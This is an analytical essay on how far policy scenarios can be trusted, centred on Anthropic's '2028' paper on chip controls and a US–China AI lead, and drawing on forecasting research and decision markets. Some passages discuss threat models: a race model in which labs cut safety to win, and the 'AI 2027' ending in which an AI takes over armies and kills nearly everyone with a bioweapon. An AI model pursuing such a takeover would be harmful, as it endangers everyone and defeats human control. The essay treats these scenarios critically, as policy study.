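Adding detail to a story can't make it more likely, though it can make it feel that way. By the conjunction rule, the probability of two things both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one. China stealing an American model and then signing a treaty can't be more likely than China stealing an American model, because every future with both events includes the theft.

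Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people easily break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so the combination sounds more like Linda than "bank teller" alone.

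The psychologists tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When they changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist version as more likely. Expertise didn't help much either. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, an average of 91% thought an unusual symptom together with a typical one was more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

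The experiment closest to AI policy took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

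No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Mentioning Poland may also have alerted the second group to a route the first had overlooked. If so, they learned something from the story. But a reader of a scenario learns only about the routes its author picked, and gets no similar prompt to consider the others.

Adding a cause or a motive makes this worse. In another experiment, two groups of students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. One group ranked "killed one of his employees" lower than the other group ranked killing an employee to stop him talking to the police, although the first finding covers every motive. Scenario writers routinely supply causes and motives because a story without them is hard to follow.

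Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of judging probability. They also noted that people tend to overestimate the chance that a plan with many likely steps will succeed, and underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways. They designed their questions to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

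Students were less likely to judge a narrow group larger than the broader group containing it when they were asked for counts instead of percentages. When the psychologists asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Someone reading a scenario can similarly ask in how many of 100 futures each step would happen.

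### Multiplying the steps in *2028*

Anthropic's good scenario depends on a chain of at least five steps: Chinese labs lose compute, the measures against distillation work, American models pull 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the world's rules, and labs and Beijing become more careful.

If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic gives no figure, so the 80% is only an illustration. At 90% a step the result is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%. The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each figure already takes the earlier steps as given. A reader could therefore find every step of the paper convincing and still consistently think the whole scenario unlikely.

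The policies may still be worth adopting. If the good outcome had only a 10% chance without them, raising it to 33% would be a huge gain. Partial success has value too, since an eight-month lead might be better than a three-month one. But the arithmetic undercuts Anthropic's promise that its policies would "ensure" the good branch. On these numbers, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one step fails, and the paper has no branch for those outcomes. The same arithmetic applies to the bad branch, which needs fast Chinese adoption, successful hacking and a boom in exported data centres.

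### Jeffrey Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, published the most thorough criticism of *2028* about two weeks after it appeared. He argues that Anthropic is dogmatic because it rests its case on seven assumptions it doesn't question.

Ding first questions the short window. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028. Ding has worked in AI governance since 2017 and jokes that people have told him ever since that human-level AI is two years away. This is a little unfair to Amodei. In January 2026 Semafor reported him saying that powerful AI could be two years off, which also gives 2028, so his date had slipped once, by a year or two. Ding's more serious point is that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the risk that controls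 speed up China's own chip industry counts for more and the benefits of controls count for less.

Ding also disputes the claim that a government could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic's source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle for developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding looked at more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through weapons. He sees early signs that AI is following the same pattern. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, for a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which the AI worked.

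A commenter on the newsletter objected that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will soon improve itself. Events since then have supported the objection. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He has a stake in the matter, even though he was arguing for his own industry to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a slowdown that binds everyone can benefit the leading company.

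Faster progress weakens Ding's doubts about the date more than his doubts about diffusion. An army or a hospital still has to reorganise around a tool, however quickly the tool improves. Hacking is the exception because a small team with a strong model can act straight away, as Firefox's developers did when they used Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs. Ding's history is therefore a stronger argument against Anthropic's claims about economic and military power than against its claims about cyberattacks.

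Ding also disputes the assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. China has big cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the army and private industry. This objection is important because most of the harm in Anthropic's second branch comes through faster Chinese adoption.

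The fourth assumption is that there are only two futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarians. Ding shares the concern about AI surveillance but thinks it's a big leap from China keeping pace to repression taking root around the world. He compares it to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, which was the same mistake in the opposite direction. He also doubts that the world will divide into an American AI system and a Chinese one. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical and illustrative, but then treats them as the two available choices in its policy requests.

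Ding is less sure about the last three assumptions, which he addresses in footnotes. Anthropic says that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding grants that this has some validity, because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the state, but the rules are vague about who must report what. He also isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. On distillation, he points to an argument that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers. He adds that Anthropic is the wrong company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books, but that criticism doesn't address how much Chinese labs gain from distillation.

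Ding has a stake of his own, since his book's thesis would suffer if AI spread quickly, but he raises a problem that extends beyond this paper. He had expected the paper's bold thesis, coming from such a valuable company, to provoke more debate. He writes that many of the people best placed to criticise it either hope to work for Anthropic or already do, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. If he is right, publishing an argument openly does less to correct it than defenders of interested authors suppose.

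The Chinese state has also objected. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complains that Anthropic asked for tougher measures when it should have called for dialogue. The newspaper's stake is at least as plain as Anthropic's, and its article also leaves out that Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible" and thinks they will go best when the US is far ahead. Ding welcomes the offer of talks but doubts that a big American lead would make anyone safer.

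### What a model of the race says about a lead

Ding cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) for this doubt, the seventh objection. The paper presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower s. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

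A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently if s ≤ Δ/e. This means the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without being overtaken, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

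With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead doubles to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the leader can be completely safe. This version of the model supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead allows more care.

The sentence Ding quotes describes what happens when more teams join the race, not how big a lead should be. It comes from another version, in which each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams make things worse when capability counts for little, but they can make things better when it counts for a lot. Nobody in that version knows the size of the lead, so it can't influence anyone's choices. American and Chinese labs release models that their rivals can test, so the real race is closer to the version that supports Anthropic's argument, though the labs also keep some of their work secret.

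Ding could have found better support in the enmity variable, e. If the policies that double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. If they raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4. In the same footnote, he argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, particularly if governments ever want to use the chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, and only asks Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

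The model poses another problem for Anthropic's argument, because Δ is the gap between the top two teams, regardless of country. In the good branch of *2028*, all the leading labs are American. If the runner-up is American, setting Chinese labs back two years does not change Δ. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for safety.

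Pushing China back could still help if American labs mind each other's success less than they would mind a Chinese lab's. The model can't represent this, because it gives every team the same enmity towards every other. It could also help if American labs agreed to slow down together. Amodei proposed something like this in September, with common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies. Bauschard reports that Amodei would have them slow down by no more than their lead over China. The May paper didn't propose using the lead to slow down, and such a plan makes the claim about safety more believable.

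None of this is evidence about real labs. Armstrong and colleagues used no data, and their units don't translate into months of lead.

### A scenario without a company behind it

*AI 2027* helps test whether commercial interest causes these problems, because its authors sell no AI models. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will advance as fast as the scenario predicts. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. The scenario's own timeline suggests cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should also be much better at protecting itself.

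In the race ending, a biological attack kills nearly everyone, but Buterin argues that defences could limit it. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests that immediately detect infection might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would reduce spread about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters. Even imperfect defences might deter the strongest AI from attacking if they created a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

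*AI 2027* partly answers Buterin's argument. He acknowledges that his defences only work if local authorities that the dominant AI doesn't control are in charge of physical security. In the race ending, both governments have handed over their armies and economies to AI, and the two national systems have merged. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments would give up that much control. *AI 2027* describes one way they could, while Buterin hopes they will take a different course.

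He still thinks slowing down is good, in agreement with *AI 2027*. But if a single dominant AI is dangerous because nobody can resist it, then racing to beat China adds to the danger, and so does relying on one well-behaved superintelligence, which is how the slowdown ending turns out well. He admits that his case is speculative and warns against acting as if it were nearly certain, and he asks for the same caution about *AI 2027*.

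Vivid detail is a problem here too. A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference magazine points out that the story must assign each event to a particular month, while the forecasts behind it are extremely wide. Eli Lifland's 80% range for one of the abilities an AI needs before it can replace the best human programmers ran from two weeks to 18 months. His range for the AI becoming cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. The reviewer agreed that AI would progress quickly but thought the story read like a "backwards rationalisation" for how runaway AI progress could happen. He also quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused the scenario of making scary outcomes seem unavoidable and "burying critical assumptions". A year later, Ding made much the same complaint about her employer.

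## The case for conditional forecasts and markets

A scenario without probabilities can't turn out to be wrong, so its author can hide an assumption in it without consequence. People who prefer conditional forecasts want mistakes to have consequences. Some would have people bet money on what each policy would lead to, while others would have them publish probabilities and receive a score.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the betting version in *Policy Markets*, a web page from April 1996. He wrote that pundits have opinions about every policy, but most people are reasonably sceptical because the pundits may be serving themselves. He wanted a market where anyone who disliked the current estimate could "put up or shut up". In *Decision Markets*, a 1999 talk at his university, he described policy advice as mostly cheap talk, in which "mercenaries & ideologues" drown out everyone else.

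### Splitting a dollar

A decision market is a pair of betting markets on the same outcome, one for each choice. People who bet in the market for the choice not taken get their money back. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson, uses the example of a government deciding whether to move troops when it wants to avoid a war.

A bank takes $1 from a trader and hands over four tickets, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Each ticket pays $1 if its combination happens. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. Suppose traders then buy and sell the tickets and settle on these invented prices.

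| The ticket pays $1 if | Price |
|---|---|
| troops move and war follows | $0.04 |
| troops move and there is no war | $0.36 |
| troops stay and war follows | $0.15 |
| troops stay and there is no war | $0.45 |

The two "move" tickets together cost 40 cents, so traders think there is a 40% chance that the troops will move. The chance of war if they do move is 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 10%. The chance of war if they stay is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. A government that trusts the traders would take the 15-point gap as a reason to move the troops. But the gap may not show the effect of moving them. Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that careful design can avoid this problem.

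The tickets also provide the refund. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of war after a troop movement is 20%, not 10%. She gives the bank 10 cents and receives a tenth of each ticket. She then swaps her two "move" pieces, which are worth 4 cents together, for one whole ticket on "troops move and war follows". If the troops stay, her two "stay" pieces pay back her 10 cents. If they move, she gets $1 if there is a war and loses her 10 cents if there isn't. By her estimate, she gains an average of 10 cents whenever the troops move. She can therefore decide what price is fair without estimating how likely the troops are to move.

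Traders have produced conditional forecasts in real markets. In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, let people bet on each party's share of the presidential vote under each possible Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argue that the party could have used those prices to choose its nominee. Traders always expected some other Republican to win more votes than Bob Dole would. The party nominated Dole and he lost, but nobody can check how the others would have done.

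Without a conditional market, people have to infer an event's effect from ordinary prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) did this for a Senate race in which the Democratic candidate, Platner, might have dropped out. Suppose some news raises a candidate's chance of dropping out by 20 points and his party's chance of winning by 2 points. His departure then seems to raise the party's chance by 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, or 10 points, which is about what the post estimated for Platner. This assumes that the news affected the party's chances only by making him more likely to drop out. The post acknowledges this assumption and favors trading the conditional bets directly.

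### From advice to government

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed using markets to make decisions as well as inform them, starting with companies. Traders would buy and sell a company's shares in two markets. Trades in the first would stand only if the board dismissed the chief executive that quarter, and trades in the second only if it didn't. If the shares were clearly worth more in the first market, the company's charter would require the board to dismiss the chief executive. "Clearly" might mean that for 90% of the quarter's last week, buyers in the first market offered more than sellers in the second asked.

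A central bank might be the next to use conditional markets. Each week it would run three, one each for raising, lowering and holding interest rates. Traders would bet on an index that combined growth, unemployment and inflation over the following forty quarters, and the bank would choose an option if its market price stayed the highest all week.

After that, a whole country could adopt the system, which Hanson named futarchy and summed up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define and oversee a measure of national welfare, such as GDP adjusted for leisure, lifespan and the environment. A proposal would become law whenever traders clearly expected it to raise that measure. The result could be extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters valued and what traders thought would deliver it. Hanson didn't claim to have shown that futarchy would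 work. He compared himself to an engineer who is happy to pursue an idea with a 5% chance of success if the payoff would be thirty times the cost of trying.

An official who wants to check a scenario needs only an advisory market, whose prices bind nobody. The Pentagon nearly built one, the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. It would have estimated political trends in the Middle East under different American policies. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures".

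### Betting against an interested party

Suppose a company says that chip controls would give American labs a one-year lead, and someone opens a market on the size of the lead, with refunds if Congress doesn't pass the controls. If traders expect only four months, the company can buy and will profit if it is right. If it won't buy, readers have some reason to doubt its confidence. A sceptic like Jeffrey Ding can sell, and a congressional aide who has never seen his newsletter can still see the effect of his doubts on the price.

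The company might also buy just to push the price up, since a favourable law could be worth far more than it loses on the bets. Hanson replies that a purchase moves a price only when other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. If they know the buyer just wants a high price, they will sell to it until the price comes back down. They don't need to identify the buyer if they can roughly predict how much of this buying to expect. They will sometimes underestimate the company's motive, which leaves the price too high, but they should overestimate it just as often. On average, then, the company adds noise to the price but doesn't bias it. Its losses also reward other traders for studying the question. Hanson cites laboratory experiments, some of them his own, that support the theory.

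Hanson's reply works best when the interested party has no special knowledge, but AI companies have a great deal. If Anthropic bought heavily, other traders couldn't tell whether it wanted the law to pass or was acting on what it knew about next year's model. For companies, Hanson proposes letting insiders trade, but only under their own names. The big exchanges are moving to ban insider trading, though Hanson considers it the whole point of such markets (Roytburg 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*).

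An insider may also prefer to keep a secret, as the economist John Ledyard explains in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). Someone who alone knows that an event is certain could bid the price up to $1 at once, but then everyone would guess the secret and nobody would sell to them for less. They make more money by buying cheaply, like a person with a mild hunch, and in the meantime the price is wrong.

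Supporters can cite the record of betting markets. By Hanson's count, these markets came closer than major polls to American presidential election results in 451 of 596 comparisons, and a market at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. But Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, points out that a poll is a snapshot of current opinion, not a forecast, so beating one is weaker evidence than it seems. These comparisons also tested whether traders could predict what would happen, which is easier to check than what would have happened under another policy. Hanson also has a stake in the question. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) picks decision markets as his idea with the biggest expected impact.

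### Keeping score without money

The psychologist Philip Tetlock (not Paul Tetlock, who co-edited the book with Ledyard's chapter) wants predictions in policy debates to be scored for accuracy. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe policy debates as clashes between predictions that nobody can properly check. An advocate says that a policy "might" lead to disaster, which can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. If the disaster doesn't come, the advocate can say that it nearly did or is still on its way.

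A forecasting tournament takes away these excuses. Everyone gives a probability for the same precisely worded question, and the organisers publish the scores once the answer is known. Tetlock and his co-authors want rival camps to make "reputational bets" by agreeing in advance which results would make each side less confident. The losers then have to admit a mistake or explain why it doesn't matter, and explaining gets harder each time they lose. Tetlock and his co-authors expect people to make more careful claims from the start if they know they will have to answer for them.

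The same method works for policies. A panel gives one probability for an outcome if Congress passes a bill and another if it doesn't, and the organisers score only the forecast whose condition was met. If a company's policy staff and their critics both answered, a reader could see how much their predictions differed. The two groups might agree about what the bill would do and disagree about whether it was worth passing.

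The best evidence that scoring works comes from a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Five research teams competed to forecast more than 200 events, such as changes in the oil price and clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method for combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That method beat the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and their accuracy held up the following year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

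Forecasters may not need to bet money to be accurate. Tetlock and his colleagues found that working in teams and trading in prediction markets improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. A later University of Pennsylvania release, *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017), reported that scored polls could do better than markets. This helps governments, which can run a panel without dealing with gambling law.

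Some evidence also suggests that scoring changes people's opinions. According to the politics site Good Authority, tournament participants with strong political views moderated them once only accuracy counted. But they had chosen to enter, and their jobs didn't depend on holding a particular view. For his earlier study of 284 experts, published in 2005, Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. A lobbyist has even more reason to refuse. Forecasters can still put probabilities on the lobbyist's claims, but without the lobbyist's inside knowledge.

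### Too many contracts and too few traders

If a policy never happens, nobody finds out who was right about it, whether they bet in a market or forecast on a panel. The trader in the troop example expected to gain 10 cents if the troops moved, so a 40% chance of that made her bet worth 4 cents on average. At a 2% chance, it would be worth a fifth of a cent, which hardly pays for the research. Hanson admits that people who keep betting against an unpopular proposal may never lose anything, even if they are wrong. He suggests testing such proposals on a small scale first, but Congress can't try out national export controls in one state.

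Splitting a policy into its parts makes this worse. Ledyard imagines an official considering a contract for a private firm to run a district's schools. One market predicts test scores with the contract and another predicts them without it. If the two prices are equal, the official learns that the contract won't help but not which clause is responsible. To find out, the official would need separate bets for each combination of clause versions. With three clauses and two versions of each, Ledyard counts 4 × 2³ = 32 securities, only two of which will pay out.

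Anthropic's package in *2028* has at least five parts, from smuggled chips to exports. If Congress could accept or reject each one separately, the same formula gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 securities. A market on the whole package would need far fewer, but like the paper, it would not separate the effects of the parts.

Unconditional forecasts have problems too. In another of Ledyard's examples, a software company runs a market on when its product will ship. Traders put a 75% chance on a late release in October. The managers see the price, drop the component causing the delay, and ship in August. The traders who gave the useful warning lose their money, so next time they will keep quiet or try to guess what the managers will do. Bets that applied only if the company kept the component would have protected them.

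Ledyard and his colleagues tested markets with few traders and many possible outcomes. In one set-up, three people traded on three linked yes-or-no events, which could turn out in eight ways. In another, six people traded on eight events, with 256 possible results. Each person saw part of the evidence, and the researchers measured how close the final prices came to the estimate of someone who had seen all of it. The ordinary markets mostly did worse than the same kind of people answering alone.

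The best remedy in these tests was the market scoring rule, a method Hanson invented that combines a market with a scored forecast. A sponsor posts a starting probability and anyone may change it. In one version, a person who moves it from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, and pays the sponsor if the amount is negative. Someone who raises the posted probability of war from 10% to 20% receives 69 cents if there is a war and pays 12 cents if there isn't. On average, they gain about 4 cents if the true chance is 20% and lose about 4 cents if it is 10%. They don't need anyone to take the other side. If the sponsor starts a yes-or-no question at 50%, it can't lose more than 69 cents in total, however many people take part, unless it multiplies all the payments to attract more effort.

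Hanson also argues that a market which decides important policies can't stay thinly traded. If it did, interested parties could move the price cheaply, and other traders would join to profit by betting against them. But this argument is weaker if Congress can ignore the price, because a company then has less reason to manipulate it and other traders have less reason to bet against the company. An advisory market would probably need a sponsor, who would choose the questions. Like a scenario's author, an interested sponsor could leave out a cheaper policy that would work almost as well.

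## Do scenario exercises improve judgement and decisions?

Psychologists and management researchers have tested some of the claims that advocates and critics of scenarios make about how people react to them. Their experiments measure whether people change their minds, make better choices, or forecast more accurately. A scenario that achieves one of these may not achieve the others. For example, a persuasive story can change many people's minds while making their forecasts less accurate.

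Better forecasts don't always produce better choices either. Suppose an official will close a fishery if the chance of a collapse is above 20%, and the true chance is 30%. One adviser says 19% and another says 60%. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score (0.44 against 0.60, where lower is better), but following that advice keeps the fishery open. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that picking the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse results.

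### What one scenario does to an expert

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three workshops at American transport agencies that were choosing which roads, railways and ports to fund over the next 30 years. The agencies invited company owners, transport executives and government planners who knew the region, and told them their views would feed into the real plan.

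A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then sent each expert a brochure about one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of organisation. On the morning of the workshop, the 10 to 15 people with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need if it came true. Each person divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful, placing poker chips on a shared sheet. Then they answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their scenarios and verdicts to each other, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

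At an ocean port, the researchers compared 404 judgements that experts made about 15 investments before the workshop with their judgements at the end of the morning, after a single scenario. By then 288 had changed, either between yes and no or only in confidence. Of the changed judgements, 62 concerned investments that the group had voted useful in its scenario, and 39 of those became more favourable. Another 70 concerned investments that the group had voted wasteful, and 48 of those became less favourable. The experts at a state transport department reacted similarly.

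The effect is moderate. Of all 288 changes, 47% were favourable. At that rate, about 29 of the 62 judgements on useful investments would have become more favourable, so the scenario seems to account for about ten of the 39 that did.

The experts had no reason to think their scenario was especially likely, because the researchers had assigned it at random. Some of the change in the experts' views may still have been sensible. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that compute decides who leads in AI, and that chip controls are worth 10 points in that future and nothing otherwise. She values the controls at 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If she learns from a scenario that the controls would be worth 12 points in that future, her estimate should rise to 4.8. But if the scenario gives her no new evidence and just makes that future feel like a 60% chance, her estimate mistakenly rises to 6. Phadnis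 and colleagues asked only for a recommendation and a level of confidence, so their results don't separate learning from this mistake.

A congressional aide who reads only Anthropic's *2028* is in much the same position as the experts after their morning session, when each had worked on only one future. But Anthropic chose the aide's future, whereas the experts' futures were assigned at random. If the aide's opinion changes, it will probably move towards the policies that look useful in that future. The paper's second branch does little to prevent this, because compute matters just as much there. The aide also doesn't hear, as the experts did in the afternoon, from people who worked on a different future and can explain why the same policy looked wasteful in it.

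The aide might be easier to persuade than the transport experts. Anthropic names its preferred policies and explains how they would work, while the experts had to judge for themselves what each investment would do in their scenario. But the aide might also be harder to persuade, because they know who wrote the paper and can allow for that.

People who are certain are less likely to change their minds. At the port, experts who began completely sure of a judgement changed it 37% of the time, compared with 71% for all judgements. A scenario therefore has the most influence on undecided readers, who are the people an interested author most wants to reach.

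The study has several weaknesses. It had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so many of the 288 changes may be ordinary wavering, though that wouldn't explain why the changes followed the scenario. The experts also decided which investments counted as useful, by voting in front of each other shortly before they answered the questions again, so some may just have been keeping their answers consistent with their votes. The researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted beyond that day.

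### Confidence

Scenario planners often say that their method reduces overconfidence, because someone who has imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. Two experiments with students gave conflicting results. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, MBA students forecast figures such as a profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less sure.

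Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, suggest the results may conflict because Schoemaker had no control group and because his students knew more about their subject, having chosen the business issues themselves.

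The transport experts' overall confidence barely changed. By the end of the port workshop, after hearing about every scenario, they had changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence had only gone from 0.811 to 0.814. At the state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements changed, but the spread of answers from "highly certain" to "highly uncertain" stayed about the same. Some experts became more sure and others less sure, and the changes cancelled out.

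None of these studies shows whether a change in confidence was an improvement. Whether people should become more or less confident depends on how often they are right, so someone who feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time should become less confident. Researchers have to wait for the outcomes to measure this, and the port's investments had a 30-year horizon.

Most people who read scenarios about AI in 2028 are probably more like the undergraduates than the MBA students, because nobody has experience with that technology. If familiarity explains why the two experiments had different results, an AI scenario is more likely to make readers overconfident than humble. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

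### Choosing a policy

The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, examined what experts would choose to do. Twenty-seven experts each picked one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that kind of infrastructure.

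The experts chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after discussing several scenarios. The second most flexible strategy rose the most, from 12% to 23%, while setting money aside rose from 7% to 11%.

AI policy involves a similar choice between writing fixed chip controls into law and letting an agency tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. The workshop results suggest that officials who have considered several futures will lean towards adjustable controls. Anthropic's claim that this year's decisions will determine the future of AI pushes them towards fixed ones.

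But the workshop doesn't show that the flexible choices were better. Flexibility can cause delays, and Phadnis and colleagues point out that an engineering society had graded American roads "D", so experts may have thought some projects were urgent in any future. The experts also read in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for, although the answers were anonymous. The 351 answers came from 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than answers from 351 people would be.

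A laboratory experiment gives better evidence that scenarios can improve choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for a fishery with both economic and environmental goals. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the method in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Participants used a computer dashboard to build policies and see how they would turn out. The researchers randomly gave each person a display of either separate scenarios without probabilities or forecasts with probabilities.

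The dashboard allowed 79 combinations of policies, of which 18 had a relatively high expected value, meaning that they did well on average. Five of the 18 were also robust, meaning that they did well across a wide range of futures. People in both groups explored the options in much the same way and were equally good at finding policies with a high expected value. But the scenario group was more likely to choose one of the five robust ones. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because that group paid more attention to the worst futures.

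People in the forecast group were also more likely to agree that they tended to picture one future and plan for it. Only their display showed how likely each future was, but this extra information didn't seem to help them.

This is good evidence for the kind of scenario set that the Centre for Future Generations and the UK government publish, because participants were randomly assigned to displays and because the robust policies were also good on average, so participants didn't have to give up much to be safe. However, the experiment didn't support everything its designers expected. Columbia University had described the idea behind it as a prediction that scenarios would help people redesign their options, but the two groups explored the options similarly and differed only in which they chose. The fishery was imaginary, so no participant stood to lose a livelihood. Parker and Lempert also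 study scenario tools professionally, which gives them a stake in the answer.

The result is less encouraging for scenarios by interested authors, because it depends on which worst futures people see. The fishery display covered many futures, and nobody had chosen them to promote a policy. In *2028*, the only bad future is one in which Washington ignores Anthropic's advice. Concentrating on the worst futures led people to robust options in the fishery, but it would lead readers of *2028* to the policies Anthropic recommends.

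A method called scenario discovery could correct this. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* that it defines a scenario as a set of conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Analysts simulate the policy in many futures and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. If Anthropic wrote scenarios this way, it would have to describe worlds where chip controls don't produce a long lead, such as one where Chinese labs get most of their progress from homegrown skill.

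### People who rate their own decisions

Several other studies report that scenarios lead to better decisions, but they relied on participants to judge this themselves. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as losses instead of gains. They also found that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

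The first finding is more useful because researchers can detect framing bias from people's choices. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, the second relies on the students' own reports of how good their decisions were. Students who have just spent time on a careful-looking method may well feel that they decided carefully.

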